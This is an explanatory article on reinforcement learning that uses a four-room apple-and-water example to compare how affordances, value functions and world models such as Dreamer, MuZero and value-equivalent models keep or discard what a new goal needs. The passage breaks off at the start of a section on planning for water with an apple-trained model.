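# How learned world models represent action possibilities and goal-relative values, and what transfers when the goal changes

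## What are world models, affordances and goal-relative values?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. An affordance is an action or outcome that the agent can achieve in that state, such as getting through a certain door. A goal-relative value is the amount of reward the agent can expect from a state or action while it pursues a particular goal. An agent that has learned to get around a building may have stored where the doors lead, how useful each turn is for the errand it practised, or both. Either kind of knowledge can produce the same behaviour while the errand stays the same. When the errand changes, what the agent learned about where the doors lead is still correct, but its estimates of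 how useful each turn is may be wrong.

Of these terms, only "value" has a settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes "world model" as a loosely defined concept. People apply it to dynamics predictors, video generators, learned simulators and models that generate observations and actions together. Zhu's own broad definition includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions. The narrower sense, a predictor of what actions lead to, is the one that matters when goals change. This predictor can be a separate module or implicit in a network that also does other things. The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular agent. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), which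 applies the idea to reinforcement learning, gives the example that water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a) gives a score for taking action a in state s, and so defines the goal. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

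The agent often sees only an observation, not the state itself. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The agent then needs an internal summary of what it has seen and done. In a neural network, this summary is a vector called the latent state, which the network uses to make its predictions.

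Later rewards count for less. The return from a given moment is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In the overview's example, γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

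The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under some policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation E is over the next states s′ that the dynamics allow, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best next action. The value V(s) under the best policy is the largest Q(s, a) in that state. An MDP always has a deterministic best policy, which takes a highest-valued action in each state, as the review *Predictive representations* (2024) explains.

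The action value Q combines the environment's dynamics with the reward. An agent that has Q can act well for its current goal without keeping a separate model of either. This makes action values convenient but hard to reuse when the goal changes.

### An apple goal and a water goal

As an example, an agent moves through a building with four rooms. From the hall, "left" leads to an apple room and "right" leads to a storeroom. From the storeroom, "open" leads through a door to a water room, and "back" returns to the hall. Actions always succeed. Each episode (one run of the task) starts in the hall and ends when the agent enters the apple room or the water room. Entering the goal room gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

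When the apple is the goal, going left from the hall gives an immediate reward of 1 and ends the episode, so its value is 1. Opening the door ends the episode in the wrong room, so its value is 0. Going back from the storeroom gives no reward but leads to the hall, where the best action has a value of 1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going right from the hall leads to the storeroom, where the best action has a value of 0.9, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This value is high for a step in the wrong direction because Q is defined for an agent that acts well after the first step, and such an agent can turn round in the storeroom and reach the apple two steps late.

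If the water is now the goal, opening the door is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. Going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the agent goes back to the hall, it has to make a second trip to the storeroom, so going back is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Room and action | Leads to | Value for the apple goal | Value for the water goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, left | Apple room | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, right | Storeroom | 0.81 | 0.9 |
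| Storeroom, open | Water room | 0 | 1 |
| Storeroom, back | Hall | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The "leads to" column is the same under both goals. The door can be opened under either one, but the value of opening it goes from 0 to 1 when the goal changes. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which provides the affordance of getting coffee even when the agent ought to go to sleep.

### Model-free and model-based agents

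A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. A model-based agent learns or uses the dynamics and the reward function, and computes what to do by applying the Bellman equation to this model or searching ahead through it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes model-free agents as caching responses from past experience and model-based agents as simulating possible futures at decision time.

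Suppose one agent of each kind has mastered the apple goal, and the reward then moves to the water. Once the model-based agent learns about the new reward, either from an instruction or by seeing it, it can recompute its values without taking a step. It sets all four values to 0 and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. The first pass gives "open" its value of 1, the second gives "right" 0.9, and the third gives "back" 0.81, which completes the water column.

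The model-free agent has only the apple column. Suppose it uses Q-learning, a standard method that moves the stored value of each action it takes towards a target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next room. To keep the arithmetic simple, each update sets the stored value equal to the target, and the agent always takes the action with the highest stored value. In the first episode it goes left, receives nothing, and lowers the value of "left" from 1 to 0. In the second it goes right, because "right" now has the highest value in the hall, 0.81. In the storeroom "back" has a value of 0.9 and "open" has a value of 0, so it goes back. After this first round trip, each further one multiplies the values of "right" and "back" by 0.81. Both values approach 0 but never reach it, so the agent keeps walking between the hall and the storeroom and never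 opens the door, although it can.

Practical agents avoid this trap by sometimes acting at random. If the agent picks a random action one time in ten, it opens the door on one storeroom visit in twenty and starts learning from there. It still has to learn new values, which *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023) describes as a drawback of value-based methods in general, because a changed reward function requires a new Q-function even if the environment is the same.

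Zero-shot transfer, in the plain sense, is performance on a new goal without further training on it, so the model-based agent's recomputation qualifies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition that also excludes planning, because planning puts together behaviour that the learned representation did not already encode. An agent that handles a new goal well by planning may therefore not count as zero-shot under the stricter definition, and results that rely on different definitions are not always comparable.

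### Four kinds of change

"A new task" can mean several things, and what an agent can keep depends on which of them has happened.

| Change | In the example | Still correct | Out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New reward over known outcomes | Water pays 1 and the apple pays 0 | Where every action leads | The values for the old reward |
| New goal state | The agent must reach the storeroom | Where actions lead, as far as the agent has learned it | The values for the old goal |
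| New layout | The storeroom now lies to the left of the hall | Rules that name no place, such as "a door leads to the room behind it"; the worth of apples and water | Which action leads to which room; values tied to the old plan |
| New dynamics | The door jams | The worth of apples and water; the other three transitions | What "open" does, and every value that relied on it |

Di Ventura and colleagues formalise the change of reward as a family of MDPs with the same states, actions, dynamics and discount but different reward functions. Experimenters call a test that changes only the reward "reward revaluation". The switch from apple to water changes only the reward because both rooms end the episode under both goals.

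A new goal state is a special case of a new reward, in which the agent receives 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so one network can serve many goals. Rewards can express preferences that no single goal state captures, such as valuing an apple at 1 and water at half as much, with a small penalty for every step. In experiments, changing the goal state can also change the dynamics unnoticed. If reaching the storeroom now ends the episode, for example, "open" and "back" are no longer available there. If an agent receives a goal that it never came near in training, its knowledge of the dynamics elsewhere may not help it much.

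Layout and dynamics are harder to separate than the table suggests. If an agent has stored "right leads to the storeroom", moving the storeroom changes where its actions lead. If the agent instead reads the floor plan from its observations, the same rules apply and only the plan changes. *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on generalisation, discusses a common setting in which tasks differ only in their starting state, and includes several environments from the Procgen and Minigrid benchmarks in it. So whether a new level of a game has new dynamics depends partly on how the researcher defines the state.

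The jammed door changes the dynamics on any reading, and a test that changes the dynamics while keeping the value of each outcome the same is called transition revaluation. If "open" now leaves the agent in the storeroom, one entry in the world model changes. Under the water goal, all four values fall to 0 because every route to the water went through that door. Under the apple goal, the value of "open" rises from 0 to 0.81 because the agent can still go back for the apple, and the best policy stays the same. Real cases are rarely this mild. Even small mismatches between a simulator and reality can cause conventional methods to fail, according to the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

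Much of the literature on generalisation treats these changes together, using the contextual MDP, in which a parameter called the context selects one MDP from a family. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context controls the starting state, the dynamics and the reward. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) has the context also control what the agent observes, and reports that most of the papers it compares vary the dynamics. Such results are useful but limited as evidence about goal changes, because an agent that copes with heavier objects or unseen game levels may still be unable to use what it knows for a different goal.

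### What the agent has stored

Does the agent that has learned only the apple goal store the possibility of opening the door in a form that other goals can use, or does it store only how that possibility affects value for the apple goal?

The apple values carry some information about the door. The value of "open" is 0, and it would be 0.81 if the door were jammed, so the door isn't jammed. But the values don't show what is behind it. All four would be the same if "open" dropped the agent into an empty pit and ended the episode. An agent with only these values can't distinguish that building from the original one, and it doesn't need to when its goal is the apple. If its goal changes to water, "open" has a value of 1 in the original building and 0 in the one with the pit.

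Whether a model is usable for other goals is a matter of degree, so anyone claiming that it is needs to name the goals. Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish direct methods, which learn a value function that takes the reward as an extra input, from compositional methods, which learn parts and combine them to compute the values for a given reward. A direct method trained on both goals could store the apple and water columns without ever explicitly representing the "leads to" column. It would switch easily between apple and water, but its performance on a third goal would depend on how well its network generalises from one reward to another.

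In Zhu's notation, the dynamics depend on the environment e, while the reward and the policy depend on the task g, so a dataset for learning dynamics can leave g out. Zhu allows one exception, when the task description tells the agent something about the environment, as an instruction to fetch water from behind the storeroom door would. The goal can also affect the model through the agent's data. Records of an expert at fetching apples contain many left turns and hardly any opened doors, so a model trained on them may poorly predict what happens when the agent opens a door, even though its training data included no rewards.

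One agent can do more than one of these things. Zhu notes that world models and policies can share representations, and that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Animals appear to use both kinds of control. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* links model-free learning particularly to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and model-based decisions to another part, along with the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampal formation. In an artificial agent, a prediction module may encode that "open" leads to the water room while the policy encodes only which actions led to the apple. If the reward moves to the water, this agent may well turn left out of the hall, just as an agent with no knowledge of the door would.

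## Is an affordance a fact about the world or already a value?

Researchers define affordances in several ways, some as facts about the world and others as a kind of value. The storeroom door in the four-room building, for example, can be opened whether the agent wants apples or water, which fits the first kind of definition. If someone reports that an agent has learned affordances, how much the agent can keep when its goal changes depends on the definition used.

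### Gibson's postbox

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, Gibson describes an affordance as pointing both ways, to the environment and to the observer. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same ledge can be a seat for one and not for the other.

For Gibson, an affordance does not depend on the observer's needs, which affect only whether the observer attends to it. A postbox offers anyone in a community with a postal system a way to post letters. The gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held instead that a postbox invites people to post letters only when they have one to post.

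This seems to make affordances independent of reward, but Gibson also writes that perceiving an affordance means perceiving a "value-rich ecological object". Affordances can be good or bad for an animal: the brink of a cliff affords falling, and a knife affords being cut. The two claims are consistent if good and bad depend on the animal's body and way of life, not on what it currently wants. For example, a fall injures the animal whatever its goal.

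The philosopher Anthony Chemero defines an affordance as a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its environment, so it belongs to neither alone. If a robot's gripper breaks, a door it could once open no longer affords opening to that robot, even though the door and the goal have not changed.

Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein argued in *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014) that the concept of affordances covers much more than movements such as reaching and grasping. In *Situating the Embodied Mind in the Landscape of Affordances*, Rietveld writes that the relevant abilities are those available in a "form of life", which for humans includes many different practices. The landscape consists of all the affordances available in a form of life, while an individual's field consists of those that matter to them in a particular situation. Kolvoort and Rietveld (2022), in *Affordances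 for Situating the Embodied Mind in Sociocultural Practice*, treat what a practice makes available and what invites an individual as two scales of analysis.

Other writers make a similar distinction. *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit action* (2018) argues that whether an affordance prompts someone to act depends on its relevance to their concerns. *The field of invitations* (2023) argues that affordances alone can't account for behaviour, so psychologists also need the concept of an invitation. In the four-room building, the door is always part of the landscape, but it is in the agent's field only when the goal is water. An agent that stored only its field would have to revise it with every new goal.

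### Affordances as achieved intents

The 2020 theory of Khetarpal and colleagues makes the landscape side of this distinction precise. An intent I_a gives, for each state s, a target distribution over the next states that action a should bring about. The action satisfies its intent in s, within a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, if

d( I_a(s), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ ε

Here P gives the true dynamics and d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each next state. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. An affordance is a set of state-action pairs in which the action satisfies its intent.

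Suppose the intent of "open" in the storeroom is to be in the water room. If the door works, the distance is 0 and the pair belongs to the affordance. If the door is jammed, the distance is 1 and the pair is excluded at any tolerance below 1. If the door sticks one time in five, the intended probabilities for the water room and the storeroom are 1 and 0, but the true ones are 0.8 and 0.2. The distance is half the sum of the two differences, (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so the pair is included at a tolerance of 0.25 but excluded at 0.1.

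This calculation doesn't use the reward, so moving the reward from the apple to the water doesn't change the result. The affordance also differs between the original building and the one with a pit behind the door, while the apple values don't. The distance from the intended outcome is 0 in the original building and 1 in the one with the pit.

Khetarpal and colleagues also bound the value an agent can lose by planning with the intents as if they were the true dynamics. If, for every state and action, the intended and true probabilities differ by at most ε in total, the loss is at most 2εγR_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound holds for both apples and water because it depends on the reward function only through R_max. But it is loose. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1.8, which is more than any value in the four-room building.

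The affordance does depend on the intents. Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid. If the intent is any change of position, the affordance contains every move that doesn't run into a wall. If the intent is to move left, it contains only the leftward moves from cells with no wall on their left. The grid and its dynamics are the same in both cases. A guard who tries the storeroom door to check that it is secure intends to stay in the storeroom, so trying the door satisfies the guard's intent only if the door is jammed.

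A designer, a planner or a learning process can supply the intents, and those intents can already encode a goal. Suppose a designer who cares only about apples gives every action the intent of reaching the next room on the way to the apple. From the storeroom, the next room is the hall, and from the hall, it is the apple room. The affordance then contains only "back" in the storeroom and "left" in the hall, which is the best policy for the apple goal. Khetarpal and colleagues have the agent treat state-action pairs outside the affordance as impossible when it plans, so this agent could never plan a route to the water.

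### Affordances as predictions of how well a policy will do

*Affordance as general value function* (Graves, Günther and Luo, 2020) starts from Gibson's phrase "either for good or ill" and defines an affordance as an action possibility together with a prediction of how well the action will turn out. Its main example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The driver needs to know whether turning now will end in a collision, but doesn't need to forecast every car's position along the way.

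They represent the action possibility as an option, a standard device in reinforcement learning for a skill that lasts several steps. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy π to follow, and a probability β(s) of stopping in each state s. The prediction is a general value function, which has the form of an ordinary value function but can add up any numerical signal c, called the cumulant, in place of the reward:

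V(s) = E[ c₁ + γ(s₁)c₂ + γ(s₁)γ(s₂)c₃ + … ], with γ(s) = γ · (1 − β(s))

Here s₁ and c₁ are the state and the signal after the first action, and the expectation is for an agent that follows π. In the car, the cumulant could stand for safety, comfort or fuel use, and one option can have a separate prediction for each.

In the building, one option goes right from the hall, opens the door and stops in the water room. Its cumulant is 1 for entering the water room and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the prediction is 1 from the storeroom and 0.9 from the hall. These are the values of "open" and "right" for the water goal, so in this case the affordance is a goal-relative value. But the cumulant doesn't have to be the reward, so the agent can learn this prediction while all its rewards come from apples, and the prediction is already correct when the reward moves to the water.

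Graves and colleagues point out that an agent can learn such predictions from data gathered while following another policy, but the updates can become very noisy if the two policies differ a lot. An agent that has mostly fetched apples and hardly ever opened the door faces this risk.

The prediction also combines possibility with delay, reliability and the policy's behavior. A value of 0.9 from the hall means certain success on the second step, but a single attempt at a door that opens nine times in ten would also score 0.9. If the policy always turned back at the storeroom, the prediction would be 0 even though the door works. In this model, the option's set of starting states represents possibility alone, and it doesn't depend on the cumulant. Graves and colleagues regard learning the full model, including the options, as much harder than learning the predictions.

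### SayCan's kitchen robot

The robot system SayCan put a similar idea into practice. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a kitchen robot a set of short skills, such as "pick up the apple", and trained a value function for them with a reward of 1 if a skill succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Without discounting, the expected return under this reward is the probability of success, which they called the skill's affordance.

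When a user gives an instruction, a language model scores each skill by how likely its description is as the next step. The system multiplies this score by the skill's probability of success, carries out the skill with the highest product, and repeats until it chooses "done". The probability of success is needed because a language model may suggest vacuuming up a spilled drink when the robot has no vacuum cleaner.

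In the storeroom, a skill for opening the door would have a success probability of 1. The language model would give the skill a low score for "fetch me an apple" and a high one for "fetch me some water". The success probability would stay the same for both instructions, because it is a value for the skill's own small goal and doesn't depend on the user's larger goal.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, compared with 67% when it used only the language model's scores. The difference was largest on the 11 instructions that depended most on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where the rates were 64% and 18%. So estimates of success helped the system choose feasible steps for many different requests. They didn't test whether a value function trained for one skill carries over to another,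 since each skill was trained on its own success criterion.

The success estimates also came from value functions learned by reinforcement learning, while the robot acted with separate policies learned by imitation because these succeeded more often. SayCan's affordance score was therefore only a proxy for the robot's chance of success.

### Affordances that hold across tasks

The 2020 definition covers one MDP at a time. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, extend it to a distribution of tasks that can differ in dynamics as well as rewards. They work with robots that move blocks on a table, and they define intents over whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of only the next state.

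They distinguish task-agnostic intents, which depend on the robot's body and what is in front of it, from task-specific intents, which depend on its goal. Picking up a red block is their example of a task-agnostic intent, because the robot can lift a visible block with nothing on top of it whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. Stacking the red block on a blue one is task-specific, because it suits a robot building a stack but may be useless or wrong for one that should put all the blocks in a box.

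A set of affordances is distribution-robust if, for every state s and skill o in it,

Pr[ d( P_I(· | s, o, T), P(· | s, o, T) ) ≥ ζ ] ≤ δ

The probability is over tasks T drawn from the distribution, P_I is the intended distribution over trajectories, P is the true one, and ζ is the tolerance. This definition allows the skill to miss its intent in at most a fraction δ of the tasks. The same paper uses it in a theorem about when an agent's policy must encode a partial world model.

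Suppose the agent works in many buildings that look alike, and the storeroom door is jammed in one out of twenty. Opening the door is a robust affordance at δ = 0.05. If the door is jammed in six out of twenty, opening it is not a robust affordance at that threshold, even though the door in front of the agent may work. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the intent stays the same, the distance between an action's intended and actual outcomes is the same in every task. An action that satisfies its intent in one task therefore satisfies it in all of them.

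This makes the stacking example awkward. A robot that should be boxing the blocks can still put the red one on the blue one. The task changes only whether stacking is worth doing. The paper's example of placing one block inside another fits the definition better, because this is possible only in the few tasks that include a hollow block of the right size. The formula does let the intended trajectories vary with the task, so a designer could make stacking task-specific by writing different intents for different tasks. Value would then enter through the intents, as it did with the apple-directed ones.

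### How independent of goals can stored knowledge be?

Goal independence therefore comes in degrees. SayCan's success probabilities don't depend on the current instruction, but each one depends on a skill's own goal. A distribution-robust affordance holds for most tasks in one distribution but may fail in a task outside it, and it still depends on the chosen intents. The transition "open leads from the storeroom to the water room" doesn't depend on any intent. An agent that has stored it can work out whether opening the door suits the guard, someone who wants water, or anyone else. But an agent that knows only that opening the door fails the guard's intent can't tell whether the door leads to water or to a pit.

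But even a transition is defined in terms of states, and a situation can be divided into states in many ways. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues that values can be found in this division too. She imagines three machines that work in the same hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their height, one finds its way through and needs only a floor plan, and one clears the paths and needs the location and weight of each obstacle. Someone who saw only the three sets of states could guess which machine had which job.

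Aronowitz accepts that in machines like these, the states merely reflect the value. The designer fixes the reward first, then picks the representation that best balances the plans it allows against the computation it requires. Aronowitz argues that people are different because language, culture and their own past also shape how they divide up possibilities. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a movement changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion.

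Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, but who still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?". On her view, this division is part of what Masha values, so Masha is ambivalent. A sceptic could say that Masha has simply kept an old habit of thought. The experiments on event boundaries show only that such divisions have sources other than current values, so they don't settle the question. Aronowitz says she has found no study of whether past values survive in these divisions.

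Aronowitz also argues that her view explains behaviour better. Hamza always picks the best option for birds from the options as he has divided them, but when he buys windows he sorts them into single- and double-pane, although a visible coating matters more to birds. If he keeps sorting options in ways like this, she would call him ambivalent about birds, while the sceptic would say that he has the right values and a poor representation. The difference matters little for transfer, since either way Hamza won't choose well for birds until he divides up the options differently.

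An agent that has only ever fetched apples could treat the water room and the pit as a single state, "finished without the apple", and all four of its action values would still be correct. Its model would also correctly predict that "open" leads to this state. But its states could not express the intent of being in the water room, and it could not learn by planning whether there is water behind the door.

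## When does training make a model discard what the current goal does not need?

Whether an agent learns to treat the water room and a pit as one state depends largely on which errors its training penalises. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that agents can in principle combine a world model with new rewards. But some agents plan with a model trained only on quantities tied to the current reward, and such a model can lack what a new goal needs.

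The differences are easier to see in a slightly larger building, where the storeroom has a near door and a far door. One is blue and leads to the water room, the other is grey and leads to an empty closet, and entering either room ends the episode. The blue door is the near one in half of all buildings and the far one in the rest, and the agent can't see the doors from the hall. When the goal is the apple, both doors are worth 0 and their colours don't matter, but when the goal is water, the agent needs the colours to choose the right door.

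### Reconstructing observations

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from images and train their policy on trajectories imagined with that model. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, set out the loss of its third version, DreamerV3. An encoder turns the current image x and a summary h of the past into a vector z, and h and z together form the latent state. From this, a decoder tries to reproduce the image, while two other predictors estimate the reward r and whether the episode continues, c. A dynamics predictor has to guess z from h alone. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss for one step is

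L = −log p(x | z, h) − log p(r | z, h) − log p(c | z, h) + L_dyn + L_rep

The last two terms measure how far the guess is from the encoder's output. L_dyn moves the guess towards the encoder's output, and L_rep moves the encoder's output towards the guess, which makes the latent state easier to predict. Both terms stop having an effect once the gap is small enough.

Training uses gradients to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In Dreamer, the latent state receives gradients from the image, reward, end-of-episode and prediction terms of the loss, but not from values or the policy, which aren't part of that loss.

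To reproduce a picture of the storeroom, the model has to record which door is blue in its latent state, whatever the goal. It can more easily lose details that take up few pixels, because they add little to the reconstruction error. If the doors were the same colour apart from a tiny blue dot on one of them, the model might well ignore the dot.

Tamassia and colleagues describe Dreamer's latent states as partially dependent on the training rewards. When they blocked the gradients from image reconstruction, Dreamer's performance collapsed. Their tasks, four-room mazes and a box-pushing puzzle, gave a reward only on success, so reward alone provided little signal for training the latent state. Their own variant of Dreamer, which also learned to predict labelled facts such as the agent's coordinates, did equally well without the image gradients. Training the latent state therefore required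 informative targets, but these didn't have to be images. The environments were small, and the main experiments used three training runs per condition.

### Predicting future latent states

Joint-embedding models have no decoder. An encoder f maps each observation to a latent state, and a predictor g estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. A simple loss is

L = ‖ g( f(o), a ) − f(o′) ‖²

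where o and o′ are the observations before and after action a. The only gradients that reach the latent state come from the gap between the predicted and actual next latent states.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) learns a latent world model from recorded trajectories that contain no rewards. The goal is an image supplied only at planning time. The encoder turns this image into a latent state, and the planner scores each candidate action sequence by how close its predicted outcome is to that state.

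Although no reward shapes such a latent state, it can lose more information than Dreamer's can. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (*Bridging State and History Representations*, 2024) point out that an encoder that gives every observation the same latent state makes the next one trivial to predict. Training commonly treats the target f(o′) as fixed when computing gradients, so that it can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Ni and colleagues give theoretical reasons why this can prevent the encoder from making all latent states the same.

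Training can still cause less drastic forgetting. From the hall, the agent can't tell which door will be blue, so it can't fully predict a latent state that records the colours. Dropping the colours removes this prediction error, which creates pressure to discard them regardless of the reward.

Latent states can also contain too much detail. According to Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, world models that take their latent states from frozen, general-purpose vision models inherit detail that is irrelevant to the task. Their method compresses these latent states without reward labels, and they report more precise control than with earlier approaches. This gives designers a reason to discard some detail even when they aren't using rewards.

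### Predicting only reward, value and policy

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero. Its encoder turns past observations into a latent state. Its dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A third function predicts a policy and a value from each latent state. MuZero has no decoder and no loss for matching latent states.

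During training, MuZero starts from a recorded situation and runs its model forward five steps, using the actions the agent actually took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the observed reward, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the policy produced by a tree search. Gradients from the errors at step five pass back through all the earlier steps to the encoder. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the latent state is trained only to predict the current reward and the values and policy for that reward.

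Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's latent state doesn't need to match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. They write that the agent can instead "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

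A MuZero agent that fetches apples could therefore drop the door colours without increasing its training loss, but it won't necessarily do so. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) trained MuZero on five games with an added decoder, which encourages the network to retain visual detail. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the average score was 359 with the decoder and 383 without it. In Pong the scores were 19.7 and 20.1, and in Ms. Pacman the agent with the decoder scored higher. Retaining visual detail did little harm to performance in these games, which suggests that the pressure to discard it was weak.

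The decoder accurately reproduced the stones on a Go board, at least for positions like those from late in training, but it couldn't reproduce the ball in Breakout. An agent that plays Breakout well presumably tracks the ball, so the latent states may have contained information that the decoder failed to read out. The decoder's gradients also shaped those states, so we can't tell from this experiment how much information an ordinary MuZero agent keeps.

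### When can two situations share a latent state?

Bisimulation is a precise rule for merging states without losing anything that matters for a given reward function. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. One way to find the groups is to start with all states in one group and keep splitting any group whose members break the rule.

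For the apple goal, the halls split off first, because going left from a hall gives a reward of 1. The storerooms split off next, because going back from one leads to a hall. No further split is needed, so all the storerooms share one group, whichever way their colours are arranged, and all the rooms that end the episode share another. For the water goal, the near door gives a reward of 1 in some storerooms and 0 in others, so the storerooms split by colour arrangement. The halls then split too, because going right from them leads to different groups of storerooms. This makes five groups instead of three. An agent with only the three apple groups can't recover the five water groups by planning.

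Ni and colleagues compare bisimulation with two other rules. A latent state that only has to give the optimal action values can merge more situations than bisimulation allows. Suppose the only action in one room gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while the only action in another gives no reward but leads to a reward of 1 one step later. With γ = 0.9, both actions have a value of 0.9, although their immediate rewards and outcomes differ. A latent state that has to predict the next observation can merge fewer situations than bisimulation allows.

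| What the latent state must predict | Reward of 0.9 now or 1 a step later | Blue door near or far, for the apple goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best action values | Can merge them | Can merge them |
| Reward and next latent state (bisimulation) | Keeps them apart | Can merge them |
| Reward and next observation | Keeps them apart | Keeps them apart |

Ni and colleagues prove that a latent state that meets the condition in any row of this table also meets the conditions in the rows above it. They place agents like Dreamer in the last row. They list MuZero's exact row as unknown, since it predicts rewards and values but has no loss term that makes the predicted next latent state match the encoder's.

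They also prove that correct action values and correct latent dynamics together determine the reward. For the apple goal, going right from the hall has a value of 0.81 and leads to the storeroom, where the best value is 0.9. The reward for going right must then be 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. So an agent can encode its old reward function without having learned to predict rewards separately.

### Value equivalence

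The same issue arises for the model's predictions as for its latent states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should capture only what planning will use. They start from the Bellman operator of a policy π, which performs one step of the value calculation:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

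Here v is any function that gives each state a number, and the expectation is over the policy's actions and the resulting next states. For a given set of policies and set of functions, a model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same result as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a building's near door leads to the water room, but a model predicts that it leads to the closet. Suppose also that the set of functions contains only the best values for the apple goal, which are 1 in the hall, 0.9 in the storeroom and 0 in every room that ends the episode. For a policy that opens the near door, the environment and the model both give 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 in the storeroom, so the model is acceptable.

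If we add a function that is 1 in the water room and 0 elsewhere, the environment gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 but the model still gives 0, so the model is no longer acceptable. But if every policy in the set turned back at the storeroom, no function could reveal the model's error about the door.

The set of acceptable models shrinks because each pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state that the model's transition probabilities must satisfy. With five states and three actions, there are 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 probabilities. Three sufficiently different policies and five linearly independent functions make 15 pairs, which give 75 equations and leave only the true dynamics. A function that is a weighted sum of others already in the set adds no new constraint. So if a model handles a policy's apple values and water values correctly, it also handles that policy's values when apples are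 worth 1 and water is worth 0.5.

In practice, planning uses value functions, a small subset of all functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that each policy in a given set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set contains every policy, many models usually satisfy this condition, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far a model is from meeting this condition.

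If values depend on one part of the state but not on another, these models can assign any dynamics to the second part, however wrong. Grimm and colleagues' example is the background of an image. Such models are useful because a small network can use its capacity for what affects the reward. But the guarantee covers every policy under only one reward function, so it no longer applies when a new goal changes that function.

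### Planning for water with an apple model

Suppose an agent has learned a model that perfectly satisfies proper value equivalence for the apple goal. The model ignores door colours and maps both doors to one latent state, "finished without the apple".

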